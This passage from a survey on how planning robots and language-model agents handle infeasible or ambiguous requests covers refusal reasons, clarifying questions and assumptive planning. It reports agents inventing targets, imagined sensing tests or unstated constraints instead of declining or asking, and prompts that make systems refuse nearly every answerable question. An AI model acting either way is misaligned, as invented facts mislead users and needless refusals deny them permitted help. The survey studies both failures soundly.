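Excuses can also help with Request B, the umbrella in the kitchen, if the translator first adds the umbrella to the object list as an item with no known location. The excuse is then that the umbrella is in the kitchen. If the umbrella has a single location variable, the definition, taken literally, forbids this excuse because the goal is about that variable. To allow this excuse, a modeller would have to relax the rule to forbid only the value "office".

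Request C, watering the plant, has no excuse. An excuse can consist only of objects and facts that the vocabulary covers, and no change to either creates a predicate for "watered". Without that predicate, nobody can write the goal, so the search cannot start.

The outcome can be worse if the translator has replaced "water the plant" with (at plant kitchen) and nobody has recorded where the plant is. The search might then return the excuse that the plant is in the office, meaning that the robot could do the task if the plant were there. That sounds like a real reason, but if a person confirmed the location, the robot would move the plant to the kitchen without watering it. An agent should therefore look for excuses only after the goal has passed the vocabulary check.

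The vocabulary check supplies the reason for refusing Request C. The agent can truthfully say that its model has no predicate or action for watering, but not that these are the only things missing. For example, once a modeller adds a watering action, it will probably need a watering can and a tap.

### Explaining failure by simplifying the task

*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) calls the explanation of unsolvable tasks largely open and understudied. It notes that certificates mainly serve automatic verification and may explain little in complex domains. Besides excuses, it describes explanation by abstraction, in which a program removes detail from the model until a plan appears. The removed detail indicates what prevented a plan. In *Why Can't You Do That HAL?* (2019), Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues used a hierarchy of such simplified models to produce short reasons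 that people could understand, and supported the method with user studies.

Welt, Lodemann and colleagues, in *Calculating Optimal Corrections for Unsolvable Planning Problems*, look for the smallest set of non-goal variables whose removal makes a task solvable. Trying every single variable, then every pair, and so on soon involves too many sets, so they use each failed removal to narrow the search. Suppose the candidates are x, y and z. If the task is still unsolvable without x, any correction must remove y or z. If it is also unsolvable without both x and z, the correction must remove y. Each failure gives a set of variables, and every later guess must include at least one variable from each of these sets.

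On deliberately altered competition problems from nine domains, this method found the smallest correction for 329 of 388 tasks, while trying sets in order of size found it for only 50. Welt and colleagues caution that the problems don't necessarily resemble the mistakes human modellers make.

The smallest correction may also be a poor explanation. In Request A, removing the fact that the archive is locked makes the task solvable, but so does removing the robot's location, because the robot could then pick up and put down boxes anywhere. Each correction involves one variable, but only the first would help someone with a key. Welt and colleagues suggest, as future work, giving variables different weights, which might let a modeller favour the correction that involves the lock.

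When a request has several parts, the reason may be a conflict between them. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, describe a parent who wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match. Dinner and the match are both in the evening, so they form a minimal unsolvable subset, a set of goals that can't all be achieved although every smaller selection from it can. The minimal correction sets are {dinner} and {match}, since dropping either makes the rest possible. An agent can use the unsolvable subset to explain why the request is impossible and the correction sets to suggest how to make it possible. For a single goal like Request A, the only correction is to give up the request, so an excuse is more useful.

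Fouilhé and colleagues had 131 people plan a family's afternoon with 19 goals, 224 minimal conflicts and 313 minimal corrections. Participants tried to choose the most valuable set of compatible goals, which was worth 27 points, and all of them could ask for explanations. For 65 people, the system offered fixed questions and template answers. The other 66 could ask in their own words, and language models translated the questions and answers. The conversational group averaged 20.8 points and the template group 20.5, not a significant difference. On two questions in a later survey, the conversational group rated the explanations as significantly more helpful.

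In the conversational group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher, but this may be because more motivated people both asked more questions and scored higher. The study also did not test requests outside the model, because the researchers had switched off the component that turns new wishes into formal goals so that everyone would face the same task.

### No representation, impossible or forbidden

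Once the agent knows what is missing, it has to put the refusal into words. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, list five conditions that must hold before a robot accepts a directive to do X:

1. Knowledge: the robot knows how to do X.
2. Capacity: it is physically able to do X, both now and normally.
3. Goal priority and timing: it is able to do X right now.
4. Social role and obligation: its role obliges it to do X for this person.
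5. Normative permissibility: doing X violates no normative principle.

The program first checks whether the robot has any script or plan for the goal. If not, the robot says it doesn't know how. Otherwise, the program checks role and safety before the robot attempts the task. If the attempt fails, the robot gives the specific reason when one is available.

In a demonstration by Briggs and Scheutz, a person told a small humanoid robot at the edge of a surface to walk forward. The robot's sonar detected no support, so it refused. When the person repeated the command, the robot replied that walking was unsafe, because the missing support was now among its beliefs and triggered a safety rule. The person promised to catch it, which counted as an exception to the rule, and the robot walked when told again. Because the robot gave its reason, the person knew which assurance to offer. The demonstration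 was a proof of concept with hand-written explanations, and Briggs and Scheutz left systematic evaluation to future work.

For a planning agent, "I don't know how" is too coarse. It could mean that the model can't express the goal, that no plan exists, or that the planner ran out of time. These differ from each other and from a prohibition:

| Statement | Evidence the agent needs | What the person can do |
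|---|---|---|
| "My model has no representation of watering" | A failed match with the vocabulary | Water the plant, or have someone extend the model |
| "No plan can get box1 into the archive while it is locked" | A proof that no plan exists, and an excuse | Unlock the archive |
| "I found no plan in the time available" | A search that ended early | Allow more time or simplify the request |
| "I may not enter the archive" | A rule that covers the action | Ask whoever can change the rule |

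If the agent gives the wrong reason, the person will probably try the wrong remedy. Someone who hears that watering is impossible may look for a fault with the plant or the tap. If the robot says the archive is forbidden when it is only locked, a colleague with a key has no reason to offer it. The agent should therefore state only what it has evidence for.

With Request C, the agent can't check most of Briggs and Scheutz's conditions, because its rules use the same vocabulary as the rest of the model. A rule against spilling water near computers can't apply to a watering action that the model lacks. The lack of a prohibition is therefore not evidence that watering is allowed, and the agent shouldn't call it either forbidden or permitted.

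The order of the checks can also mislead the person making the request. If a robot has no plan for a task and is also forbidden to do it, Briggs and Scheutz's program stops at "I don't know how". That is true, but it may encourage a helpful person to teach the robot the forbidden task. An agent that knows of a relevant prohibition should probably mention it too.

A refusal's tone should also depend on its reason. Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019) argue that a refusal's face threat, roughly how much it damages the other person's self-image, should be proportional to the severity of the norm violation in the request. Asking a robot to water a plant violates no norm, so the refusal shouldn't sound like a reproach.

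### Agents that act when they should decline

In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), Yeke, Temirel and colleagues tested how often models that plan for robots from camera images decline instructions they can't properly carry out. The benchmark has 1,250 images from five robotics datasets and 6,069 instructions. To create the instructions, they had a vision-language model describe each scene, used fixed rules to select suitable objects, and used templates to turn those objects into instructions. The eight categories of instructions include those with absent objects, unclear references, contradictory demands, and demands for abilities the robot lacks, such as smelling whether an orange has gone bad.

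| Model | Instructions declined |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18.8% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 9.2% |

The models declined 41.3% of instructions about missing objects, the category closest to Request B, but only about 18% of those that needed a missing ability, which is closer to Request C. When GPT-5.4 failed to decline, it most often picked one of several possible targets without asking. It invented a target in 430 cases, and in 188 it proposed a physical test, such as squeezing an object to check whether it was soft, although the robot had no sense of touch. GPT-5.4 Mini's rate of declining fell from 14.2% with no reasoning to 9.8% at the highest reasoning setting.

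These rates depend heavily on the instructions. The default prompt told the model to say what it would do to complete the task and didn't mention declining. On a subset of 1,000 tasks, adding examples and an explicit policy on when to decline raised the rate from 18.2% to 93.6% for Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 and from 15.4% to 88.6% for GPT-5.4 Mini. Developers have since released newer models, so the low figures are better evidence about the default prompt than about the limits of current agents.

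Some of the benchmark's labels also don't suit a planning agent. Of the 6,069 instructions, 957 are labeled for refusal but ask for something that is already true, such as turning off a monitor that is already off. The empty plan achieves such a goal, so a planner should answer "it's already off" instead of refusing.

The robot should decline every instruction in the benchmark, so a robot that refused everything would score 100%. Yeke and colleagues' results therefore can't show how many reasonable instructions the better prompts would make a robot refuse.

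### Agents that decline when they should act

*When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured both errors, though for questions and not for instructions to act. Its benchmark, AbstainEQA, pairs 1,636 answerable questions about indoor scenes with 1,636 that an agent should decline, including questions that assume something false, depend on taste or require opening a box. The best model in the main comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro, declined 42.79% of the unanswerable questions, and humans declined 91.17%.

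The published recall and precision also imply how often a system declined answerable questions. The table shows this for Gemini 2.5 Pro (in a separate run), for a smaller model, and for HM-EQA, a system that explores a building before it answers:

| System and prompt | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, default | 44% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, default | 29% | 9% |
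| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, coarse prompt about abstaining | 76% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fine-grained prompt | 62% | 41% |
| HM-EQA, default | 27% | 21% |
| HM-EQA, coarse prompt | 82% | 65% |
| HM-EQA, fine-grained prompt | 99% | 100% |

The prompts made both systems decline more questions, both answerable and unanswerable. With the fine-grained prompt, HM-EQA refused almost every question, so its near-perfect score on unanswerable questions doesn't show that it can recognize them. Larger models may distinguish the two better under such prompts, but Wu and colleagues report prompting results for only these two systems.

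How much harm a stricter prompt does also depends on how many requests are reasonable. In a preliminary study, Wu and colleagues asked 50 people to write questions for a robot and found that 32.4% of the 500 questions lacked necessary context. At that rate, Qwen2.5-VL-7B would sort 0.324 × 0.29 + 0.676 × 0.91 ≈ 71% of questions correctly with its default prompt and 0.324 × 0.76 + 0.676 × 0.42 ≈ 53% with the stricter coarse prompt. The coarse prompt would be worth using only if a wrong answer did considerably more harm than a needless refusal.

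Fine-tuning mostly taught Qwen2.5-VL-7B which wordings tended to appear in unanswerable questions. The fine-tuned model declined 83% of the unanswerable questions, and 89% of its refusals were correct. But the results barely changed when Wu and colleagues trained a version with randomised images, and a small text classifier did about as well. The model might therefore refuse a question beginning with "who" even when the scene shows the answer.

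A formally constrained agent compares each request with an explicit model, so it needs such cues less, but it has its own sources of false refusal. The translator may fail to connect "parcel" with box1, although the translators described earlier wrongly refused at most 3 of 45 expressible goals. The initial state may be out of date, so the agent still treats the archive as locked after someone has opened it. A precondition may be too strict, or a safety rule may lack a sensible exception.

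People will probably notice false refusals less often than wrong actions. They can see a plant in the wrong room, but someone who hears the robot say "I can't do that" may just carry the box themselves. If the log then records the refusal as correct, nobody will look for the error. A specific reason makes the mistake easier to catch, because a person who hears that the archive is locked can check the door and correct the robot.

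The correction may itself be wrong. Briggs and Scheutz's robot walked off the edge because a person promised to catch it, and its program had no way to check whether the person would. An office robot that accepts "the archive is open now" risks little more than a wasted trip. Before it accepts that a chemical cabinet is safe to open, it should check for itself or ask someone with authority over the cabinet.

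## Asking the person who made the request

If the agent refuses and gives a reason, it is up to the person to offer the missing key or fact. The agent can also ask for it, but a question takes up the person's time, which is wasted if the agent can't use the answer.

### Four kinds of question

| Question | Office example | What the answer supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Which listed thing is meant? | "Bring me the box": box1 or box2? | A choice between objects in the model |
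| What value is missing? | "Deliver box1": to which room? | A value for an empty place in the goal |
| What does an unknown word mean? | "Bring the parcel": what is a parcel? | A synonym, or a concept the model lacks |
| Would a substitute goal do? | "I can't water the plant. Shall I bring it to your office?" | Consent to a different goal |

The agent can work out the first two kinds of question from its model. A delivery goal needs an item and a room. The request "deliver box1" doesn't specify the room, and the possible answers are the four rooms on the object list.

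*Take That for Me* (Oyama, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) studied how a household robot chooses between objects it has already mapped when it hears an instruction such as "bring me that cup". The robot turns towards the speaker's voice and gives each object three probabilities, based on the words used, the direction of pointing, and whether the speaker chose the Japanese word for things near the speaker, near the listener or far from both. It multiplies the three and passes the five most likely objects to GPT-4o, which picks one or asks a question. The robot may ask only once, and if the answer doesn't identify the object, it takes the most likely one. With voice location and questions, the robot did about 1.3 times better than without them when it could see the speaker, and 2.0 times better when it couldn't. These ratios cover both features together, so they don't show how much the questions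 contributed.

An unknown word is harder, because the agent can't tell beforehand whether the answer will fit its model. For example, "parcel" may be another name for a box, but "water" has no counterpart in the model.

The agent's domain model can always represent a substitute goal, since the agent builds it from its own vocabulary. But a person who asked a robot to water a plant might agree to have the plant moved because they believe the robot will then water it. The agent should therefore say what the substitute leaves undone and keep the original request on record as unmet.

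### Answers the agent can represent

For Request B, the umbrella in the kitchen, the agent can ask what kind of thing an umbrella is and where to find it. The answer "Something you can carry, in the kitchen" gives the planner the type and starting location it needs.

*Integrating Human-Provided Information Into Belief State Representation Using Dynamic Factorization* (Chitnis, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, 2018) shows how a robot can store such answers when it is unsure of them. The robot has a fixed list of object types and the properties each type can have, but it doesn't know which objects exist. When a statement mentions an unfamiliar object, the robot adds a probability distribution for each property mentioned.

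A statement can also link the locations of objects. Suppose the robot believes that box2 is in the kitchen or the office, and someone says that the umbrella is in the same room as box2. The robot keeps one joint distribution over both locations, so if it finds box2 in the office, it also knows that the umbrella is there. If the joint distribution would be too large, the robot stores the statement separately and uses it only when a query requires it.

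The list of properties doesn't grow, however, so Request C fails. If the robot asks what "water the plant" means, the person might answer "pour water on the soil until it's damp". The office model has no terms for pouring, soil or dampness, and asking about each of these would produce more words that the model lacks. The answer could still be useful to a modeller who reads the log, but the robot would have to refuse, as it would have without asking.

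Before asking a question, an agent can therefore check whether different answers would change what it does. The answer to "Which room?" would, and so would the answer to "Shall I bring it to your office?", because a yes gives the agent a goal and a no means it does nothing further. The answer to "What does 'water' mean?" would make no difference unless the agent can learn.

*CLARA* (Park, Lim and colleagues, 2023), an early system for language-model robots, similarly sorted commands into clear, ambiguous and infeasible, and asked questions only about the ambiguous ones. The right category depends on the robot. If someone says "he looks tired, can you help him?" and there is coffee nearby, a cooking robot has a clear task, a massage robot may need to ask for details, and a cleaning robot can't help.

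CLARA first has a language model translate the command 15 times, each time with different worked examples in the prompt and the objects in a different order. It then measures the average distance in meaning between the translations. For "pick a block", three translations might name the yellow, red and blue blocks, so the distance would be large. If the distance is above a threshold, CLARA prompts the language model with the list of the robot's possible actions to determine whether the robot can do the task. If the output is "yes", CLARA treats the command as ambiguous and asks a question; if it is "no", CLARA treats the command as infeasible.

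The three language models tested classified 45%, 56% and 71% of commands correctly. These models are long out of date, but better ones might not fix a weakness in the design, which is that agreement between translations shows only that the translator is consistent. If a translator turned "water the plant" into (at plant kitchen) all 15 times, the command would look clear. An agent with an explicit model should run the vocabulary check first and measure disagreement only among goals that pass it.

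### KnowNo: asking when more than one option survives

How much disagreement justifies a question? Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, answered this with KnowNo, a method that sets the threshold from data so that the robot makes errors at no more than a chosen rate. It works as follows:

1. A language model reads a text description of the scene and the instruction, and proposes four possible next actions, labelled A to D. The program adds a fifth option, "E) an option not listed here".
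2. The language model answers its own multiple-choice question. The probability it gives each letter y is that option's confidence, f(x)ᵧ, where x is the whole prompt.
3. The program keeps every option whose confidence reaches a threshold.
4. If exactly one option survives, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it shows the surviving options to a person and asks for a choice.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical technique for turning uncertain guesses into sets that contain the right answer with a known probability. It requires N calibration cases, which are past scenarios where someone has marked the correct option yᵢ. Each gets a score

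κᵢ = 1 − f(xᵢ)ᵧᵢ

which is high when the language model had little confidence in the correct option. For a permitted error rate ε, the program finds

q̂ = the ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ / N quantile of κ₁, …, κ_N

where the brackets mean rounding up. In other words, it sorts the N scores and takes the one at position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉. An option survives if its confidence is at least 1 − q̂.

Take N = 9 and ε = 0.2, with these sorted scores:

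0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60, 0.85

The position is ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, so q̂ = 0.60 and an option needs a confidence of at least 0.40. Here are two requests to the office robot, with invented confidences:

| Option | "Bring the box to the office" | "Bring the mailroom box to the office" |
|---|---|---|
| A: deliver box1 | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| B: deliver box2 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| C: deliver both | 0.05 | 0.03 |
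| D: go without a box | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| E: not listed | 0.03 | 0.03 |

For the first request, both A and B remain, so the robot asks which box. For the second, only A remains, so the robot sets off.

The guarantee follows from a counting argument. If the new case comes from the same source as the nine old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten ranks among them. The program drops the correct option only if its score is higher than the eighth-smallest old score, so that it ranks ninth or tenth, which happens at most 20% of the time. This holds even if the language model's confidences are inaccurate, but there must be enough old cases. For an error rate of 5%, the formula gives a position within the list only if N is at least 19.

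The 20% is an average over possible calibration sets, so the result with any one set could be worse. Ren and colleagues therefore used 400 cases and a stricter internal error rate, chosen so that the guarantee holds for 99% of calibration sets. For a target error rate of 15%, their formula gives an internal rate of about 11%. For tasks with several steps, they score each sequence by the step at which the language model was least confident in the correct action.

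In one experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences but had been told only some of them. With a target success rate of 75%, KnowNo chose the right plan in 76% of 50 trials and asked for help at 58% of steps. A simpler method, which adds options in order of confidence until their combined confidence reaches a chosen total, needed help at 72% of steps to achieve the same planning success rate. Without any help, the robot planned correctly in 41% of trials.

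With a weaker language model, KnowNo still meets its target success rate but asks for help more often, because its guarantee limits only errors. In a kitchen task with a target of 85%, the robot met the target with both PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, but it needed help in 67% of cases with PaLM 2 and 86% with GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 favoured multiple-choice options D and E regardless of their content.

### When the right action is not on the list

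Option E seems to cover requests from outside the model. If E is correct and remains among the options, the person names the missing action. Ren and colleagues assume the robot can carry out whatever the person names, so they count the case as a success.

Request C breaks that assumption. Suppose the four listed options all move the plant somewhere, and E survives alongside one of them. The robot asks, and the person says "water it". Conformal prediction has worked as intended, because the surviving set contained the right answer, but the plant still isn't watered. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee of task completion depends on the robot being able to execute the actions, on a text description that includes the relevant objects, and on people answering truthfully. In the kitchen task, the robot chose the right plan in 87% of cases but completed only 76% of the tasks.

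If E is correct but only wrong options survive, the person sees that none is right and stops the robot, provided there are at least two. If there is only one, the robot carries it out without asking. The error rate allows for such misses, but only on average over all requests. Suppose 50 of 1,000 requests are inexpressible and ε is 15%. The guarantee permits about 150 misses, so the robot could misread all 50 inexpressible requests and still meet its target.

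A separate calibration set of inexpressible requests would fix this problem if it were large enough. But people keep thinking of new things to ask for, and the counting argument doesn't apply to a request unlike any in the set.

For a formally constrained agent, E also combines two situations that require different responses. The translator may have left out the right goal even though the model can express it, and the agent can then make a plan once the person states the goal. Or the model may be unable to express the right goal, so the agent can't plan for it even after the person answers. Replacing E with two options would let the agent ask in the first situation and explain its limits in the second.

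### Whether a question is worth asking

KnowNo asks whenever two options remain, even if the choice makes no difference. If box1 and box2 both hold printer paper, the person probably doesn't care which one arrives. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to ask only when the answer is likely to improve the result. In the paper's example, an agent is choosing between two flights with the same airline but different arrival times. Asking about an arrival deadline would help the agent choose, while asking which airline the traveller prefers would only reveal something about the traveller.

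They define the residual query value of asking about z after the conversation h as

g(h, z) = Q(h, z) − V(h)

Here, Q is the expected result if the agent asks about z now, and V is the expected result if it carries on as it otherwise would, which may include asking questions of its own. The value of asking differs from the amount of information in the answer. Suppose an agent must guess a coin toss and can ask either how the coin landed or which number someone drew from 1 to 1,000. The number carries about ten times as much information, but only the coin's result raises the chance of a correct guess, from 50% to 100%.

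The value of asking also depends on what the agent does with the answer. An agent that ignores how the coin landed gains nothing from asking. Likewise, asking "What does 'water' mean?" has zero value for an office robot that can't represent the reply, however informative.

CLEAT estimates this value by running the same conversation, with the same hidden user goal, in five versions from each chosen point. The agent continues without the extra question in two versions, asks a promising question in two more and asks a different question in the fifth. CLEAT uses the differences in results to train a small program, the controller, to predict a question's value, and to train the agent to use the answers. As the agent improves, the same question may become more or less useful, so new runs keep updating the controller. In use, the controller selects the question with the highest predicted value,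 and the agent asks it if that value is above zero.

Huang and colleagues tested CLEAT on a small language model, Qwen3-4B, in ten settings. It had the highest average score in all ten, although some of the margins were small:

| Setting | Before training | Best alternative method | CLEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 26.7% | 50.5% | 63.7% |
| Judging whether an instruction needs clarification | 65.7% | 77.5% | 84.0% |
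| Answering questions that omit information | 38.7% | 46.3% | 48.4% |
| Telecom customer service | 20.0% | 24.2% | 24.9% |

The telecom margin is smaller than the variation between training runs. The result on judging instructions is the most relevant here, because an agent loses points both for not asking about an incomplete instruction and for asking about a complete one.

Another comparison supports the distinction between value and information. When the team steered training towards the most informative questions instead of the most valuable ones, scores were lower in all six settings they compared. In airline and telecom customer service, scores fell below those with no steering. A likely reason is that the questions used up turns the agent needed for the task.

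CLEAT chooses what to ask about from a fixed list of at most six things. Another language model simulated the users. The benchmarks mostly set no penalty for asking a question, and Huang and colleagues treated the penalty as zero in those cases. The agent therefore learned which questions help with the task, but not how many a busy person would tolerate.

### Three ways to fail at asking

*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) examines what goes wrong when coding agents receive vague instructions. It uses GPT-4o to rewrite each of 750 programming problems in three ways, giving 2,250 tasks. One version leaves out the goal, so "return the sum of all even numbers" becomes "process them". Another leaves out a condition, such as the requirement that a palindrome be the shortest possible. The third replaces an exact term with a loose one, such as "organize" for "sort". A scripted user answers the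 agents' questions for up to five turns.

Li and colleagues describe three main failures:

- **Silent assumption.** The agent picks a likely meaning and proceeds. Asked to "organize" a list by its "id" field, CodeLlama-70B sorted it in ascending order without checking. This was the most common failure when agents had only one turn.
- **Generic questions.** The agent notices a problem but asks something like "can you provide more details?", which doesn't tell the user what is missing.
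- **Invented constraints.** The agent makes up a condition, for example that the data is already sorted, and so avoids having to ask.

For comparison, GPT-5-Coder asked whether "organize" meant sorting and, if so, in which order.

Over a whole conversation, GPT-5-Coder recovered 95% of the missing details, in an average of 1.5 turns each. Claude Opus 4.1 recovered 93% in 1.9 turns, and Qwen2.5-Coder recovered 64% in 2.4. Aider, a coding tool running GPT-5, averaged 1.6 turns per recovered detail but recovered only 40% of the missing details. The average counts only recovered details, so an agent that stops early can look efficient.

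In a separate test, GPT-4o solved 89% of the problems when given the missing information and 9% without it. The gap would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because reviewers kept only tasks that nobody could solve without making assumptions. The benchmark also doesn't measure how often agents ask needless questions, because all the tasks were ambiguous and the agents had instructions to ask. The agents date from 2025 or earlier.

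A formally constrained agent can ask specific questions because a missing value in the goal shows what to ask about. Silent assumptions and invented constraints are harder to notice, since a planner will return a valid plan for whatever goal the translator wrote. One safeguard is to require a source for every fact in the goal, either a phrase in the request or an answer from the person. If the translator turns "deliver the box" into (at box1 office) and nobody has mentioned the office, this check catches the guess before the robot moves.

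### Learning a concept from the conversation

Some agents can extend their vocabulary by talking to people. *Improving Grounded Natural Language Understanding through Human-Robot Dialog* (2019) describes a robot that tells the user when it hasn't heard a word before and asks whether the word means the same as one it knows. It can also ask about nearby objects and then apply the new concept to objects elsewhere in the building. If asked for the heavy box, for example, the robot could learn "heavy" from things within reach and then look for a heavy box in another room.

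In planning terms, such a robot gains a predicate that it can recognise by perception. That is enough for "heavy", which only helps to pick out an object, but not for watering. A robot that had learned to recognise dry soil could report that the plant needed water but would still have no action that made the soil damp.

Innes and Lascarides (2019), in *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness*, designed an agent that can learn of new variables and actions. A factored Markov decision process describes a situation by a set of variables, gives the probability that each action will change them, and assigns rewards to the results. The agent starts with only some of the variables and actions, and it can't observe the other variables or take the other actions. An expert who knows the full problem watches and sometimes tells the agent that a different action would have been better.

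From that correction, the agent learns that the better action exists, which it may not have known, and that in at least one situation matching what it observed, this action is better than the one it took. The expert refers only to "the last step" because a full description could include dozens of unfamiliar variables. By default, the agent assumes the advice holds in every situation that looks the same to it.

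Conflicting advice from an expert can reveal that the agent is missing a concept. Suppose the agent has no variable for rain. On Monday, the expert says that an umbrella would have been better than a sun hat. On Tuesday, the expert says the sun hat would have been better, although both days look identical to the agent. If the expert is always right, the days must differ in some way that the agent doesn't represent. In *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (2018), the agent can ask the expert what was different between two such moments. The reply introduces at most one new term, which in this example would be "rain".

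The agent then adds the variable and works out what it affects. Innes and Lascarides have it keep its earlier estimates of which variables influence which, so that it doesn't lose what it has learned. In their experiments, the agent learned optimal behaviour on both small and large problems, and it learned faster when it kept these estimates. They also show that it will eventually behave almost optimally even if it starts without variables or actions essential to the task.

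These results depend on an expert who is cooperative, never wrong and speaks a formal language the agent already understands. An office worker who says "no, not like that" offers much less. The agent in these results also learns by trying actions, but a formally constrained agent isn't allowed to try an action its model doesn't yet define. Hearing the word "water" also doesn't give a robot the physical skill to tip a watering can. Through dialogue, the office robot can learn that it lacks a predicate and an action, and what to call them, but someone still has to supply and check the definitions.

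### The burden on the person and the reuse of answers

Every method in this section requires work from people. Labelling KnowNo's 400 calibration cases took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for tasks with several steps. After that, the kitchen robot still asked in two-thirds of cases. In Innes and Lascarides's method, the expert interrupts only if enough time has passed since the last correction and the agent is either doing badly or taking too long. The 2018 agent asks only when its evidence leaves many candidate models open.

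Grouping questions also helps. Li and colleagues found that GPT-5-Coder tended to ask about everything it needed in one message, while Qwen2.5-Coder would ask about one detail, wait, and only then identify another it needed. An agent with a formal goal can find all the missing details first and ask "which box, and to which room?" in one message.

Storing answers saves the most effort, because nobody has to answer the same question twice. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Thea, a system in which a language model controls a robot by calling tools, including one for asking the user questions. Thea keeps preferences, conventions and lessons between sessions but discards notes about a task when the task ends.

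The office robot needs a similar distinction. It can remember "A parcel is a box" indefinitely. "The umbrella is in the kitchen" may be wrong by the afternoon, so it needs an expiry date, as beliefs have in Golden and colleagues' UNIX agent. "I meant box1" applies to only one request. Some answers also apply to only one person. The 2019 dialogue robot pools what different users teach it about words, which makes sense for "red", makes less sense for "heavy", and would be a mistake for "my office".

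The agent should be most careful when the person accepts a substitute. Someone who agrees to have the plant brought to their office so they can water it themselves hasn't agreed that "water the plant" means "bring the plant to my office". If the robot stores that as a definition, the next person who asks it to water the plant will get a valid plan for the wrong goal, with a user's approval in the log.

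## Adding objects and common-sense knowledge while acting

When nobody is available to answer a question, the agent can look around the building or draw on general knowledge about offices, cups and umbrellas. Either way, it adds to its model after receiving the request and then plans with the enlarged model. The systems that do this differ mainly in whether they keep treating the additions as guesses.

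### Assuming that an object exists

Requests like B, to fetch an umbrella that isn't on the object list, are common. Jiang, Walker and colleagues (2019) argue that service robots are likely to get commands about objects they haven't yet observed, and that trying to list everything in a home or office beforehand would be cumbersome and probably fail. But a planner that treats its object list as complete has no basis for searching for an umbrella.

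Hanheide, Göbelbecker and colleagues, in *Robot task planning and explanation in open and uncertain worlds*, gave the planner of a robot called Dora a set of assumptive actions. An assumptive action moves nothing. It only records that the robot is assuming some fact, and it follows three rules:

1. It comes before every physical action in the plan.
2. Its only effects are assumptions.
3. It can't contradict another assumption or anything the robot knows.

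Two predicates keep assumptions separate from knowledge. A(v, x) means the robot assumes that the variable v has the value x, and K(v) means it knows the value of v. The planner may use a physical action that requires v = x only where both A(v, x) and K(v) hold. A plan that relies on an assumption must therefore include a step, such as a search, that would turn the assumption into knowledge before the action.

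Most planners can't create objects while they plan, so Hanheide and colleagues put a fixed number of blank "virtual objects" on the list in advance. With one blank object, item3, the office robot could plan for Request B as follows:

1. Assume that the kitchen contains an umbrella.
2. Assume that item3 is that umbrella and is in the kitchen.
3. Move to the kitchen.
4. Search the kitchen for an umbrella.
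5. Pick up item3, move to the office and put it down.

The search in step 4 has a conditional effect: the robot will know where item3 is if it has assumed that item3 is in the room it searches. Without this condition, the planner could schedule a search of any room and count the umbrella as found.

Each assumption has a probability, which comes from what the robot has observed or from general knowledge, such as how often meeting rooms contain magazines. The planner tries to minimise

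c(π) = Σ c(aᵢ) + (1 − Π ρ(aᵢ)) R

where c(aᵢ) is the cost of action aᵢ in the plan π, ρ(aᵢ) is its probability of success, and R is the reward for reaching the goal. The second term is the reward the robot can expect to lose because an assumption may be false.

Suppose any umbrella will do, the kitchen contains one with probability 0.6 and the mailroom with probability 0.2, and R is 500. Moving costs 2, searching costs 20, and picking up or putting down an object costs 1. The robot starts in the mailroom.

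| First place to search | Cost of actions | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 26 | 0.4 × 500 = 200 | 226 |
| Mailroom | 24 | 0.8 × 500 = 400 | 424 |

The robot goes to the kitchen, although searching the mailroom would take slightly less effort. If it finds no umbrella in the kitchen, it lowers the probability that one is there and makes a new plan to search the mailroom. When no remaining plan is worth the effort, it reports failure. The model never included an umbrella as a fact, so nobody has to delete a false one.

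In tests, Dora had to find a magazine on an unfamiliar office floor, starting without a map. It succeeded about half the time, and successful searches took 22 minutes on average. Two runs ended with a flat battery. In five others, planning took so long that the robot stood still for five minutes and the run counted as a failure. Perception errors caused the remaining failures.

### Goals about things nobody has found yet

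Request B names one object, and the robot fails if no such object exists. But it can satisfy "Bring me any umbrellas you find in the kitchen" even if the kitchen has no umbrellas. Instructions like this are common in search and rescue, where a commander may ask a robot to report every injured person it encounters without knowing whether there are any.

*Integrating a Closed World Planner with an Open World Robot* introduces open world quantified goals for this purpose. Such a goal specifies what the robot should find out and lets the planner create the objects it needs, such as a person who might be in the next room. The planner treats these goals as optional and weighs the reward for achieving them against the cost. Unlike local closed-world knowledge, which applies the closed-world assumption to part of an open world, these goals relax that assumption for part of a closed world. According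 to *Planning for human-robot teaming in open worlds*, existing techniques for replanning, optional goals and actions that take time could be adapted to search and rescue, but the closed-world assumption was an additional, critical obstacle.

### Detecting and explaining surprises

A robot that plans with assumptions needs to detect when one is false. Hanheide and colleagues define a surprise as a fact in the observed state that is missing from the state the plan predicted. After searching the kitchen, the office robot expects to know where the umbrella is, so still not knowing is a surprise. A bicycle in the kitchen would be an irrelevant surprise, so Dora considers only surprises that violate a precondition of a later step.

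When Dora gives up on a task, it looks for an explanation, meaning a set of assumptions under which its actions would have led to what it observed. The planner adds new assumptions at the start of the old plan, replays the same actions and checks whether the surprising results would now be expected. An excuse, by contrast, describes a change that would make the task solvable, whether or not anything like it is true.

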